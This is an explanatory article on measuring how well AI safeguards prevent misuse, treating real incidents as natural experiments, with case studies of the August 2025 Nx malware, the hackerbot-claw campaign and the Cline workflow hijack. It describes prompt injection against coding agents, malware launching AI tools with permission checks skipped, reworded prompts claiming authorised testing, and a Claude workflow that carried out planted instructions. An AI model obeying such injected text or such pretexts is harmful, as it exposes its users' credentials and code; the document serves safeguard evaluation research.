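# Using Variation Across Real Incidents to Estimate How Well AI Safeguards Work

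## Safeguards, natural experiments and the quantity to be estimated

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or hijacking it for purposes its owner did not intend. Companies that offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants, use safeguards to withhold help with things like weapons or computer break-ins while keeping the rest of the system useful. It is unclear how much misuse this prevents in practice. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which hired experts play the attacker, but real incidents can also provide evidence. Sometimes a single attacker or piece of malware encounters many AI systems, and some comply while others refuse. In August 2025, for instance, a malicious version of the software package Nx tried to use AI coding assistants on hundreds of machines. If the systems in such a case differed only in their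 safeguards, the difference in how often they complied would measure the safeguards' effect. Epidemiologists and economists call a situation close to this a natural experiment. Whether AI incidents come close enough depends on what else differed between the systems and which cases anyone recorded.

### Where safeguards act

Trained refusal is built into the model itself. After a model learns from a large body of text, its developer trains it further, on examples of declined requests or with rewards for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. This changes what the model tends to do but leaves most of its knowledge in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a few dozen harmful examples in later training can undo this training, and a model that refuses a blunt request may comply if someone rephrases it or splits it into steps.

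A classifier is a program separate from the main model, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks whatever it scores as too dangerous. It has trouble with a task that an attacker has split across many innocent-looking requests or several accounts. Account monitoring partly covers that gap, since the provider looks at a user's behaviour over time and can suspend or ban the account or call the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back under another name.

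Permission limits matter most for agents, AI systems that run commands, open files or browse the web on someone's behalf. The operator can require a person's approval before any code runs, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little access to files or the network. These limits hold regardless of the model's output, so an agent that is following an attacker's instructions still cannot send files anywhere if it has no network connection.

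A deployment (one AI system running in one place, with its model version, settings, permissions and surrounding controls) may have all of these safeguards or only one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the least protected. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's refusal training and switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot repair copies it no longer hosts. "The safeguard" in an incident is therefore usually a bundle of several, and comparing two deployments cannot isolate the effect of any one safeguard unless somebody knows what each bundle contained.

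### How developers test them

The usual method is red-teaming, in which employees, contractors and outsiders competing for a bounty act as attackers and try to get forbidden help out of the system. Testing used to centre on the weeks before release, but people keep finding new ways round safeguards, so the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly after release. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme through which security researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

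Testers report either how long they took to break a system or how often they succeeded. For two leading models released six months apart, the AI Security Institute found that an expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests on the first, and more than seven hours on the second. This is a real improvement in the safeguard, since breaking it took about forty times as much expert time. But the result doesn't measure how many real attackers the improvement stopped, which depends on how many could spend ten minutes but not seven hours.

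The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated outcome. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is meaningful only for a specified mix of attacks, set of conditions and criterion for success. They liken comparing rates with different specifications to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly points out that a tester can change the measured harm rate of an unchanged model by changing the procedure or the scoring rule.

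Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean test result supports a lower failure rate. Suppose 520 test prompts produce no harmful answer. A model that fails once in 200 prompts is about 14 times as likely to produce this result as one that fails once in 100, so the result is good evidence for the lower rate. But a model that fails once in 2,000 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely to produce it as one that fails once in 1,000. Tests of feasible size therefore provide little evidence about the rarest kinds of misuse, which include some of the worst.

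Larger tests would help with that, but the attempts would still be the testers' own. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises tend to end once harmful content appears, and seldom measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Red-teaming mostly answers the first of three questions that Goldstein and Sastry (2024) separate in *The PPOu Framework*: whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all, how well it does so, and whether anyone uses it that way.

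### From testers' effort to real misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the tests to real attackers in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Theirs, written with researchers at the AI Security Institute, concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice with a budget under $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

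The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that threat experts consider representative. Each tester tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. Accounts stay open during the exercise, but a tester who would have lost one in real life has time added to the score; a separate team works out how much time a ban costs. The outcome is a price for evading the safeguards, in hours. A formula then turns the price into risk:

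$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of serious attempts, $D$ the expected damage from each success, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. The developer computes $R$ for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Safeguards enter through $p(t)$ only. If an attacker could make $Q$ requests a day unhindered, and getting $r$ requests past the safeguards costs $E(r)$ extra days, then

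$$p_{\text{with}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{without}}\big(r/Q\big).$$

Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and could get four a day without safeguards, but evading the safeguards adds 30 days. The attacker's chance of success on day 40 with safeguards then equals the chance on day 10 without them. The safeguards prevent misuse by attackers who would give up between day 10 and day 40.

Very little of this comes from observing attackers. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers are willing to work. The model also assumes that attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, and that each takes at least two weeks. It assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires, and that an obstructed attacker keeps making the same requests in the same order, only more slowly. The testers must be more competent on average than real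 novices and just as motivated, so the plan is to pay them for getting past the safeguards and to exclude anyone who owns shares in the company.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, but reply that a developer can choose them all to overstate the danger. That is reasonable for a decision about release, where the developer only has to show that risk lies below a ceiling. It is less useful for estimating what a safeguard does, because overstating the danger makes the estimate wrong. And the assumption about unchanged requests doesn't look cautious. If evasion takes long enough, the formula leaves the attacker worse off than with no AI at all, whereas a real attacker would presumably switch to a search engine or a competitor's model. Incidents could in principle reveal how many people try, how long they persist and what they do after a refusal.

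### The effect, and why nobody observes it

Take a set of attempts, an attempt being one try at getting an AI system to do something harmful, whether or not it works. Decide what counts as success. The effect of a safeguard on those attempts is

$$\Delta = P(\text{success without the safeguard}) - P(\text{success with it}).$$

If 30 of 100 attempts would succeed against an unprotected deployment and 12 of the same 100 against a protected one, the effect is 0.18, or 18 attempts stopped per 100.

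The trouble lies in "the same 100". In the notation that statisticians use for this problem, attempt $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, what happens if it meets the safeguard, and $Y_i(0)$, what happens if it doesn't. Each is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A real attempt meets one deployment in one state, so the record can contain one of the two values and never both. What a researcher can compute is the difference between two groups of different attempts, those that met no safeguard ($S=0$) and those that met one ($S=1$). That difference splits into two parts:

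$$\begin{aligned} &P(Y=1\mid S=0) - P(Y=1\mid S=1) \\ &\quad = \big[P(Y(0)=1\mid S=1) - P(Y(1)=1\mid S=1)\big] \\ &\quad\;\; + \big[P(Y(0)=1\mid S=0) - P(Y(0)=1\mid S=1)\big] \end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of the safeguard on the attempts that met it. The second is the gap that would have existed between the groups with no safeguard anywhere. Suppose again that 30% of unprotected attempts succeed and 12% of protected ones do, but that the protected deployments happened to attract less skilled attackers, who would have succeeded only 15% of the time without the safeguard. The safeguard then accounts for 3 of the 18 percentage points and the attackers' lower skill for the other 15, but we can't work out this split from the two observed rates alone.

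Random assignment removes the second bracket. If a coin toss decides which attempts meet the safeguard, the attempts with and without it will have similar proportions of skilled and unskilled attackers, and the remaining imbalance shrinks as the number of attempts grows. This works even if the researcher doesn't know that skill matters. Developers could run such a trial on their own traffic, but an outsider studying incidents has to hope that the safeguard happened to apply to some attempts and not to others "as if at random".

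The political scientist Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, thinks the term "natural experiment" implies too much. She defines a natural experiment as a study in which an outside factor makes treatment assignment a matter of chance, and the researcher neither designs nor knows the assignment rule. Chance alone does not make groups comparable. She illustrates this with a fan blowing at a pile of applications in alphabetical order. Nobody can predict exactly which sheets will fall to the floor, but the ones on top are more likely to fall, and surnames are correlated with ethnicity and many other characteristics.

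Applied to AI incidents, her argument gives three conditions to check. Something outside the researcher's control must have decided which attempts met the safeguard. Every attempt must have had some chance of meeting it and some chance of not meeting it. The decision must also have been unrelated to how easily the attempt would have succeeded, at least among attempts that are alike on everything the researcher can measure. This last condition does not follow from the others, and no one can test it directly. It probably holds when a provider switches on a new classifier for even-numbered accounts, but probably not when careful administrators are the first to install a security update, because they protect their machines in other ways too.

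The classic case that comes close is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water into the same streets of south London, often to neighbouring houses. One had moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the city's sewage, and the other had not. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, Snow describes 300,000 people, rich and poor, divided only by their water supply. In the first four weeks of the epidemic, cholera killed 107 of every 100,000 customers of the company with the dirty water and 8 per 100,000 of the other's. Those rates include customers in districts that only one company served, but when Snow later obtained counts for each subdistrict, the gap appeared wherever the two supplies overlapped. He identified the water supply for nearly every death in those weeks, and he knew how many people each company served. Researchers studying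 AI incidents rarely have the equivalent of the second figure, the number of attempts or users behind a count of cases.

### Three meanings of success

"Success" is still undefined here, and writers on AI misuse give it at least three meanings: the model complies with the request, the attacker completes the task, or somebody is harmed. A safeguard can affect each one differently.

Imagine 1,000 fraudsters who each ask an assistant to write a letter that will trick people into sending money. Without a safeguard, the assistant writes it for 900 of them. With a safeguard, it writes the letter for only 300 of those 900 and refuses the other 600. Of those 600, 550 find an old letter on the web and send that, and 50 give up. A fraudster also needs a bank account that can receive stolen money without the bank noticing. Only 20 of the 1,000 control one, and all 20 are determined enough to get a letter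 somewhere. Suppose that each of them finds a victim with or without the safeguard.

| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant complies | 900 | 300 | 0.60 |
| The fraudster sends a letter | 900 | 850 | 0.05 |
| A victim loses money | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A tester who counted refusals would report that the safeguard cut success by two thirds, which is correct for the first row. The opposite pattern is also possible, since a sandbox may prevent the theft even if it leaves compliance unchanged and the agent agrees to send off every file it can find.

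The AI Security Institute similarly warns that a model's compliance in its red-team tests may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Researchers can get closer to the second outcome by scoring how much practical help a model gives. The institute's *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that the models tested gave little practical help with complex crimes, while open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards gave substantially more. That suggests that safeguards can affect more than the outcome in the first row, though a helpfulness score does not measure whether anyone became a victim. Incident reports record a theft or fraud that somebody noticed, but they do not always say which model the criminals used or how well the defences performed, as the institute's *An evaluation framework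 for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* points out. A researcher who compares a refusal in one report with a theft in another is comparing different outcomes, so the difference between them does not estimate $\Delta$ for either.

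## One malicious package on hundreds of machines: the Nx attack of August 2025

The Nx attack avoids part of that difficulty. The malware sent a harmful request to people's AI tools, saved the answers, and uploaded them with whatever it had stolen, so outsiders could see both whether a machine's AI tool complied and what was stolen from that machine.

Nx is a free program that helps programmers build and test large bodies of code, distributed through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account of the attack, puts installations at about six million a week. On 21 August 2025 the team added an automated check to its code repository that let an outsider run commands by hiding them in the title of a proposed change. The team withdrew the check a day later, but it remained in older branches of the code. An attacker used it there to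 steal the token that authorises new releases, and on 26 August began publishing versions of Nx that contained malware. The registry removed them about four hours later.

*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) printed the malware's code, which ran as soon as someone installed the package. On Windows it quit at once. On a Mac or Linux machine it looked for Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, three AI coding tools. It ran each one it found, in that order, with the same written request and a limit of 200 seconds. It also started them with an option that stops the tool from asking its user for permission before acting, which mostly removed one common safeguard. The request asked the tools only to list files that might be worth stealing and save the list in a fixed place on the disk. The malware then opened the listed files and copied their contents.

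The malware did the rest of its stealing with ordinary code, which took the machine's environment variables (settings where programmers often keep passwords for online services) and access tokens for npm and for GitHub, the website where many of them store their code. It used the GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there, including each AI tool's answer, in an encoding that is trivial to reverse. *s1ngularity* (2025), the first report on the attack by the cloud security company Wiz, puts the exposure at around eight hours before GitHub disabled the repositories, and by then Wiz and others had copies.

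### Which request a machine received

The attackers kept changing the request. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, lists 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages, all published within about two hours, and found at least four wordings in the 11 versions he examined. The first openly sought cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The second claimed that the search was part of an authorised security test. The third dropped the claim and presented the job as a routine search for text files, and the fourth narrowed this to configuration files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later and more detailed analysis, lists only three wordings, but it also matches versions to the names of the leaked repositories, which all began with "s1ngularity-repository" and sometimes ended in -0 or -1. Put together, the two accounts give this schedule for the main package:

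| Published (UTC) | Version | Ending of repository name | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:32 | 21.5.0 | none | Wallets and keys |
| 22:39 | 20.9.0 | none | Wallets and keys |
| 23:54 | 20.10.0 | not listed | Authorised security test |
| 23:54 | 21.6.0 | -0 | Authorised security test |
| 00:16 | 20.11.0 | none | Wallets and keys |
| 00:17 | 21.7.0 | -0 | Security test (Wiz) or routine search (McCarty) |
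| 00:37 | 21.8.0 | -1 | Configuration files |
| 00:37 | 20.12.0 | -1 | Configuration files |

McCarty is probably right that version 21.7.0 had a separate wording. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) prints the same routine-search request, as does the Nx team's security advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces.

Someone who installed the newest Nx at 23:50 therefore received the request for wallets, and someone who installed it at 23:58 the one about a security test. Many victims didn't deliberately choose when to install it. According to the advisory, an Nx add-on for the code editor VS Code installed the latest version of the package whenever the editor opened, just to check the version number. Some people who had no Nx project lost their passwords this way. There is no obvious reason why programmers who opened their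 editor at 23:58 would have had AI tools more inclined to refuse than those who opened it at 23:50. This comes close to meeting Titiunik's conditions for a natural experiment.

The argument only holds for machines that installed Nx at about the same time, though. The first malicious version appeared at half past midnight in Paris and half past six in the evening in New York. Two hours later most of Europe was asleep and offices in Tokyo were open, so the last wording reached a different mix of people from the first. The attackers also released different wordings for different versions of Nx. At 00:16 and 00:17 UTC they released the old wording for projects that had stayed on Nx 20 and a newer one for those on Nx 21. Projects on the older line may well belong to people who update everything late, including their AI tools. A careful comparison would use only machines on one version line that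 installed Nx within a few minutes before or after a release, which would leave far fewer machines than the total.

The repository name is an imperfect record of the request's wording. If McCarty's reading of 21.7.0 and Wiz's matching of names are both correct, repositories ending in -0 came from two different requests. The upload time doesn't reliably identify the request either, because GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked passwords, still found new leaks on the afternoon of 27 August, more than ten hours after npm had removed the main package's malicious versions. Presumably some machines had kept a copy. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the security firm Socket as saying that some Nx add-on packages carried a different request from the main one. A machine could also run the malware more than once, and Wiz traced 250 leaks that contained files to 225 users. An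 analyst who treats every leak as a separate machine will overstate the amount of data.

Even a clean comparison of this kind would estimate the effect of wording on a tool, not the effect of a safeguard, since the safeguards stay the same when the wording changes. It does help indirectly, because comparing two tools' refusal rates requires knowing that they faced the same mix of requests. It also bears on whether a claim of authorisation gets an attacker past trained refusal. Wiz found that mentioning security testing led to refusals, though it gives no rate for each wording. Nichols, who read five of the leaks individually, reports in *NX Breach* that Amazon Q declined a request of this type because it could not verify the permission. McCarty later reran the wordings in a laboratory, but the leaked answers would show what happened on the victims' own machines, with their actual settings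 and files.

### What 95 out of 366 measures

GitGuardian published the first count of how the AI tools responded. Of 366 systems on which the malware targeted an AI tool, 95 wrote the requested file. This is an attack success rate of 26%, where success means that the list came into existence. With $\hat p = 95/366$ and $n = 366$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.260 \pm 0.045,$$

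or 21.5% to 30.4%. The interval covers the luck of which machines happened to be in the sample. It assumes that the 366 are independent of one another, and it allows nothing for errors in deciding what counts as a targeted system or a success. GitGuardian itself describes the 366 as systems in one passage and as interactions with AI tools in another. On a machine with three tools those are different counts.

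The other 271 wrote no file. GitGuardian infers that many of the tools refused, and some of the answers do decline in so many words, but it doesn't give a number. A reader who counted all 271 as refusals would conclude that the safeguards stopped 74% of the attempts. Wiz's analysis of the same attack shows how wrong this would be:

| What went wrong for the attacker | How often, according to Wiz |
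|---|---|
| The model refused | Almost a quarter of Claude interactions, similar behaviour in Amazon Q, less often in Gemini |
| The tool could not search outside its working folder | Almost a quarter of Gemini interactions |
| The account had no credit, or the login or settings were faulty | Recurring, no figure |
| Claude Code still required approval for skipping permission checks | Common, no figure |
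| The tool searched only Nx's own folder | Many cases across all tools, no figure |

If a quarter of the 366 systems had refused, about 92 would have done so, or one third of the failures. The true share could be somewhat higher, because a machine with two tools has two chances of a refusal, but none of Wiz's figures comes near 74%.

Safeguards also caused some of the other failures. The folder restriction is a permission limit, and it stopped about as large a share of Gemini's interactions as refusal did of Claude's. The approval step in Claude Code is also a permission limit, although Wiz classifies it as a configuration problem. An expired login stops the attack only by chance, so a developer who counted it would overstate how well its safeguards work. In the bottom row of the table, the tool searched only the Nx folder and typically listed 14 or 15 harmless files, which the malware then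 uploaded. GitGuardian counts these cases as successes for the attacker because the system wrote the file, even though the files it listed were harmless.

The refusal rate also doesn't equal the effect $\Delta$ of trained refusal, even for a single tool. An example with 100 Claude interactions shows the difference, using invented numbers for everything except the refusals. In 30 interactions, the tool has no credit or no valid login, so it never processes the request. In the other 70, Claude refuses 24 times and goes ahead 46 times, finding something useful in 23 of those 46. Without trained refusal, the 24 would presumably have succeeded at the same rate as the 46, so 12 of them would have found something. Trained refusal therefore lowers the success rate from 35 in 100 to 23 in 100, an effect of 0.12. The refusal rate is 24% if the denominator includes the broken tools and 34% if it doesn't.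 All three numbers are correct but measure different things, so a report of "almost a quarter" is ambiguous unless it describes the denominator.

The two companies also disagree about what share of victims had an AI tool. GitGuardian says 33% and Wiz roughly 50%. Each analyzed more than a thousand leaked repositories, so chance cannot explain the gap. They may have counted different things, such as tools present on the disk versus tools that responded, or treated repeated leaks differently. Neither explains its method in enough detail to tell.

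The disagreement carries over to the success rate. Files reached the leaked repositories only through the AI-made lists, so Wiz's 250 leaks with files should all come from machines where an AI tool wrote a list, far more than GitGuardian's 95. If Wiz had about 1,000 leaks and half came from machines with an AI tool, then 250 of 500, or half, produced at least some files. Wiz reports that the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. It may have divided the 250 by all the leaks, including those from machines with no AI tool, or used a stricter count that leaves out the harmless Nx files. The published figures for this one campaign, based on largely the same public data, are therefore compatible with a success rate of a quarter or a half. That difference is larger than the confidence interval of nine percentage points.

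### Two tools on the same machine

Another problem with comparing Claude's refusals with Gemini's across all victims is that users chose their own tools, and people who choose different tools may also differ in how they set up their machines and what they keep on them. But the malware ran every tool it found, and Wiz estimates that roughly 15% of victims had two or more, which would be about 150 machines in its sample of just over a thousand. On each of these machines, two tools received the same request within minutes, with the same files on the disk and the same owner. Each machine can therefore serve as its own control, which removes differences between machines and owners from the comparison, except for how the owner had set up each tool.

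The leaks contain the data for such an analysis, because the malware stored each tool's answer separately, but neither company has published it. The analysis should use the text of the answers as its outcome rather than the presence of the file, because all the tools wrote to the same place. If Claude refused and Gemini complied, the file would still exist, and an analysis based on the file would count the machine as a success for the attacker and miss Claude's refusal.

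The standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test. Here it is with invented numbers for 150 machines that each have tool A and tool B:

| | B refused | B did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A refused** | 20 | 40 |
| **A did not refuse** | 15 | 75 |

Tool A refused on 60 machines (40%) and tool B on 35 (23%). The 95 machines on which both tools behaved alike tell us nothing about which one refuses more readily, and the test ignores them. It looks at the 55 on which they differed. If the tools were equally inclined to refuse, each of these machines would be like a fair coin toss between "only A" and "only B", and we'd expect about 27 or 28 of each. Writing $b$ for the 40 and $c$ for the 15, the test statistic is

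$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-15)^2}{55} \approx 11.4.$$

If the tools were equally likely to refuse, a value this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. The estimated difference in refusal rates is $(40-15)/150$, or 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 26.

Faulty logins could also invalidate this result. People with two AI tools often use one and neglect the other, and a neglected tool whose login has expired can't refuse anything. Suppose that on 20 of the 40 machines where only A refused, B had simply failed to start. Those 20 machines provide no evidence about B's safeguards and should be left out. That leaves 20 against 15, and the statistic falls to 0.7, which is too low to be evidence of a difference. An analyst would have to read the answers and keep only the machines on which both tools worked, which is tedious but feasible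 for 150 pairs.

The order in which the tools ran is a smaller worry. Claude Code always ran first, so Gemini sometimes started on a disk that already held a finished list. This might have affected whether Gemini wrote a new list, but it is less likely to have affected whether Gemini refused.

The people with two tools are also an unusual group, probably heavier users of AI than most, so a difference found on their machines may not hold on other people's. More importantly, both deployments have safeguards, so the test could show that one refuses more than the other, but not how either would behave without safeguards. It couldn't separate the effects of the model, the tool and the settings. Comparing Claude Code with Amazon Q on the same machine might narrow this down a little. Amazon Q also runs on Claude models, so a gap between the two would suggest a difference in the surrounding software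 or the model version. But only about 5% of victims had Amazon Q, or some 50 machines in Wiz's sample, and not all of those had Claude Code too.

The best use of the data may be to combine the paired comparison with the changes of wording. If A refused more often than B when asked for wallets, but equally often when asked for configuration files, the two tools would seem to differ in how they recognise an openly criminal request. But splitting 150 machines into three or four groups leaves few in each, so only a large difference would show up.

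### What the refusals changed

The refusals changed very little for most victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classes the malware as a stealer of GitHub and npm tokens that also uses AI tools to look for other secrets, and the results match that secondary role for AI. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in the leaks. Wiz likewise puts the total at over 2,000, but found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools had listed, so the AI search contributed less than 5% of the total. In one leak that Nichols read, Gemini had refused to look for sensitive files, but the upload still contained the user's Gemini key because it was among the environment variables.

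To estimate roughly what the refusals prevented, suppose that they blocked a quarter of all interactions and that the blocked searches would have found as much as the others. The 100 secrets then came from three quarters of the interactions, and the remaining quarter would have added about 33. This could understate the harm prevented if the refusals fell mainly on the request for wallets and keys, since those were the most valuable files on the machine and a stolen wallet is harder to recover from than a stolen password. However, Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency from the attack when it published its analysis. The attackers could also have easily found these files without AI, since an ordinary script can search a disk for file names.

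The greater damage came from the GitHub tokens. Starting on 28 August, someone used them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens were still valid that morning, so cancelling them a day earlier would have prevented most of this, however the AI tools had responded. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes the whole sequence at one company. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx add-on, and the malware took the employee's GitHub token and tried to get the AI tool on the machine to search for files. Within 72 hours the intruders had used the token to gain administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud systems, where they copied data and deleted servers and databases that were in use.

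The leaks can't show whether refusals by the AI tools prevented any thefts. The malware needed a GitHub token to upload anything, so every machine in the record had lost at least that token, including those where the AI tools refused. Machines without a GitHub token left no public trace and are missing from both companies' figures.

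## Confounding: what else differs between the targets that held and those that fell

The Nx malware put the same request to every AI tool it found on a machine, but six months later an attacker using the GitHub account hackerbot-claw changed technique from one target to the next. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, the account attacked open-source projects, including some that belong to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The attacker tried twice to hijack an AI system running on Anthropic's Claude, and Claude refused. Most of the other projects ended up running the attacker's code. The two groups of targets also differed in other ways, so this contrast alone doesn't show that trained refusal made the difference. Any difference that affected both which safeguard was present and how the attack turned out is a confounder, and the comparison mixes its effect with the safeguard's.

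### Eight repositories and two kinds of attack

Many projects on GitHub use workflows, automated jobs that start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A workflow often holds a token that lets it alter the project. If it runs a stranger's code or pastes a stranger's text into a command, the stranger may be able to steal a token, as happened at Nx. The attacking account's profile described an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) concludes that a person picked the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

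*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reconstructs attacks on seven repositories from their public logs. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes what happened at Datadog, where all three work, and adds an eighth repository.

| Repository | Technique | Controls reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Malicious code in a script that the workflow runs | None against outsiders' code | Code ran; attacker stole a token |
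| Akri | Malicious line in a script that the workflow runs | None on who could start the job | Code ran |
| Microsoft, ai-discovery-agent | Command hidden in a branch name | None | Code probably ran (Sharma); unconfirmed (Cohen) |
| Datadog, datadog-iac-scanner | Command hidden in a file name | AI review that raises an alarm; protected main branch | Code ran; attacker got no secrets |
| Trivy | Malicious code in a setup step | None; token valid across the organisation | Code ran; attacker took over the repository |
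| RustPython | Command hidden in a branch name | None against outsiders' text | Command started, then failed on an encoding error |
| ambient-code | Instructions to Claude in the project's guidance file | Claude Sonnet 4.6; short list of permitted commands | Claude refused twice |
| Datadog, datadog-agent | Instructions to Claude in two issues | Claude, with warnings in its prompt and few permissions | Claude refused twice |

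The sources disagree about how many targets fell. Sharma's article alone gives three totals: code execution in at least four of seven targets, code execution in at least six, and five of seven compromised. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* repeats the figure of five, including RustPython, although the attacker's full program never ran there. Cohen counts six targets and leaves out RustPython. Hamsen and colleagues found activity in nine repositories when they read the account's log, so the table is probably still missing one.

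It is defensible to count four, five or six targets as having fallen. The attacker's code certainly ran at awesome-go, Akri, Trivy and Datadog. Microsoft is a fifth if Sharma is right that a pause of more than two minutes in the log was the attacker's program running, and RustPython is a sixth if a command that starts and then fails is enough. Datadog's own staff describe their case in two ways. Hamsen and colleagues write that the attacker successfully exploited one workflow, while Maher (2026), in the company's newsletter, *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up*, credits its controls with keeping the attack "from landing". Both are right, since the code ran but the attacker couldn't change the main branch or reach any important secret. The number of attempts is also uncertain. At awesome-go the attacker opened six pull requests and the last two worked. Sharma treats the first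 four as failures and Cohen treats them as probes, so the success rate there is either two in six or two in two.

None of this affects the main contrast, which is that Claude refused every time and most of the other workflows fell. Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held, and Cohen calls it the only control that stopped an attack at the point of execution. As descriptions of the campaign these are fair enough. As evidence about how much refusal helps, they run into this problem:

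| | A Claude model acts on the attacker's text | An ordinary script acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions aimed at an AI** | 2 repositories, 4 attempts, 4 refusals | No cases |
| **Commands aimed at the machine** | No cases | 6 repositories, code ran in 4 to 6 |

Technique and safeguard varied together, so we can't separate their effects using this campaign. Measuring the effect of refusal would require comparing Claude with an agent that lacks refusal training and receives the same instructions. The six repositories in the bottom row don't provide that comparison. The software there executes commands without judging them, and Claude's refusal training could not have helped because no model had to approve the commands first. Datadog has a language model that reviews every pull request, but it raised an alarm 33 seconds after the first malicious one appeared, when the workflow had already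 run the hidden command. The command failed that time and worked the next. Titiunik's condition is that every attempt must have had some chance of meeting the safeguard and some chance of missing it. The campaign doesn't satisfy this condition, because the attacker's choice of technique determined whether an attempt met the safeguard.

The two Datadog repositories come closest to a fair comparison. They belong to the same company and the attacks came within about two hours of each other, so differences between organisations don't confound the comparison, but the attacks used different techniques.

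It is also unclear how much harm the four refusals prevented. At ambient-code, the workflow let Claude read pull requests and post comments but not change files, so the vandalism the attacker requested would have failed anyway. Claude could have posted the false approval the attacker also requested, so the refusals there probably prevented a misleading comment and little else. Hamsen and colleagues similarly say that a successful hijack of their issue workflow would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let any code in.

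### How much four refusals prove

Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of getting Claude to comply, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ refusals in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound for four attempts is 53%. A model that complied with half of all such instructions would still comply with none of four about one time in sixteen.

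Treating these attempts as independent is generous. In each repository the attacker made two attempts on the same workflow within half an hour, and whatever led Claude to refuse the first probably led it to refuse the second. If each repository counts as one trial, $n$ is 2 and the bound rises to 78%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 independent refusals, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

Laboratory estimates suggest that the true rate is far below these bounds. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimates that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.6 at least once in 100 attempts, and a 58.4% chance of hijacking the smaller Haiku 4.5 at least once in 10. If the attempts were independent, these would correspond to about 0.24% and 8.4% per attempt, more than a thirtyfold difference. Opus would then refuse four times in a row 99% of the time and Haiku 70% of the time,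 so four refusals would hardly distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

### A Claude workflow that did not refuse

A clean record looks like even weaker evidence after what happened at Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a workflow in which Claude answered new issues, using the same Anthropic software as the workflows at ambient-code and Datadog. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could hijack the workflow by opening an issue. When he tested this on a copy of the repository, Claude carried out the planted instruction every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day.

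By then somebody else had used it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traces the real attack to 28 January, when an unknown person copied one of Khan's publicly visible tests. The hijack gave this person a way to steal Cline's publishing credentials. Cline tried to cancel them after Khan's article appeared but deleted the wrong token. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. By Maher's figure, this version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on roughly 4,000 machines. OpenClaw is not malware, but malware could have been delivered the same way.

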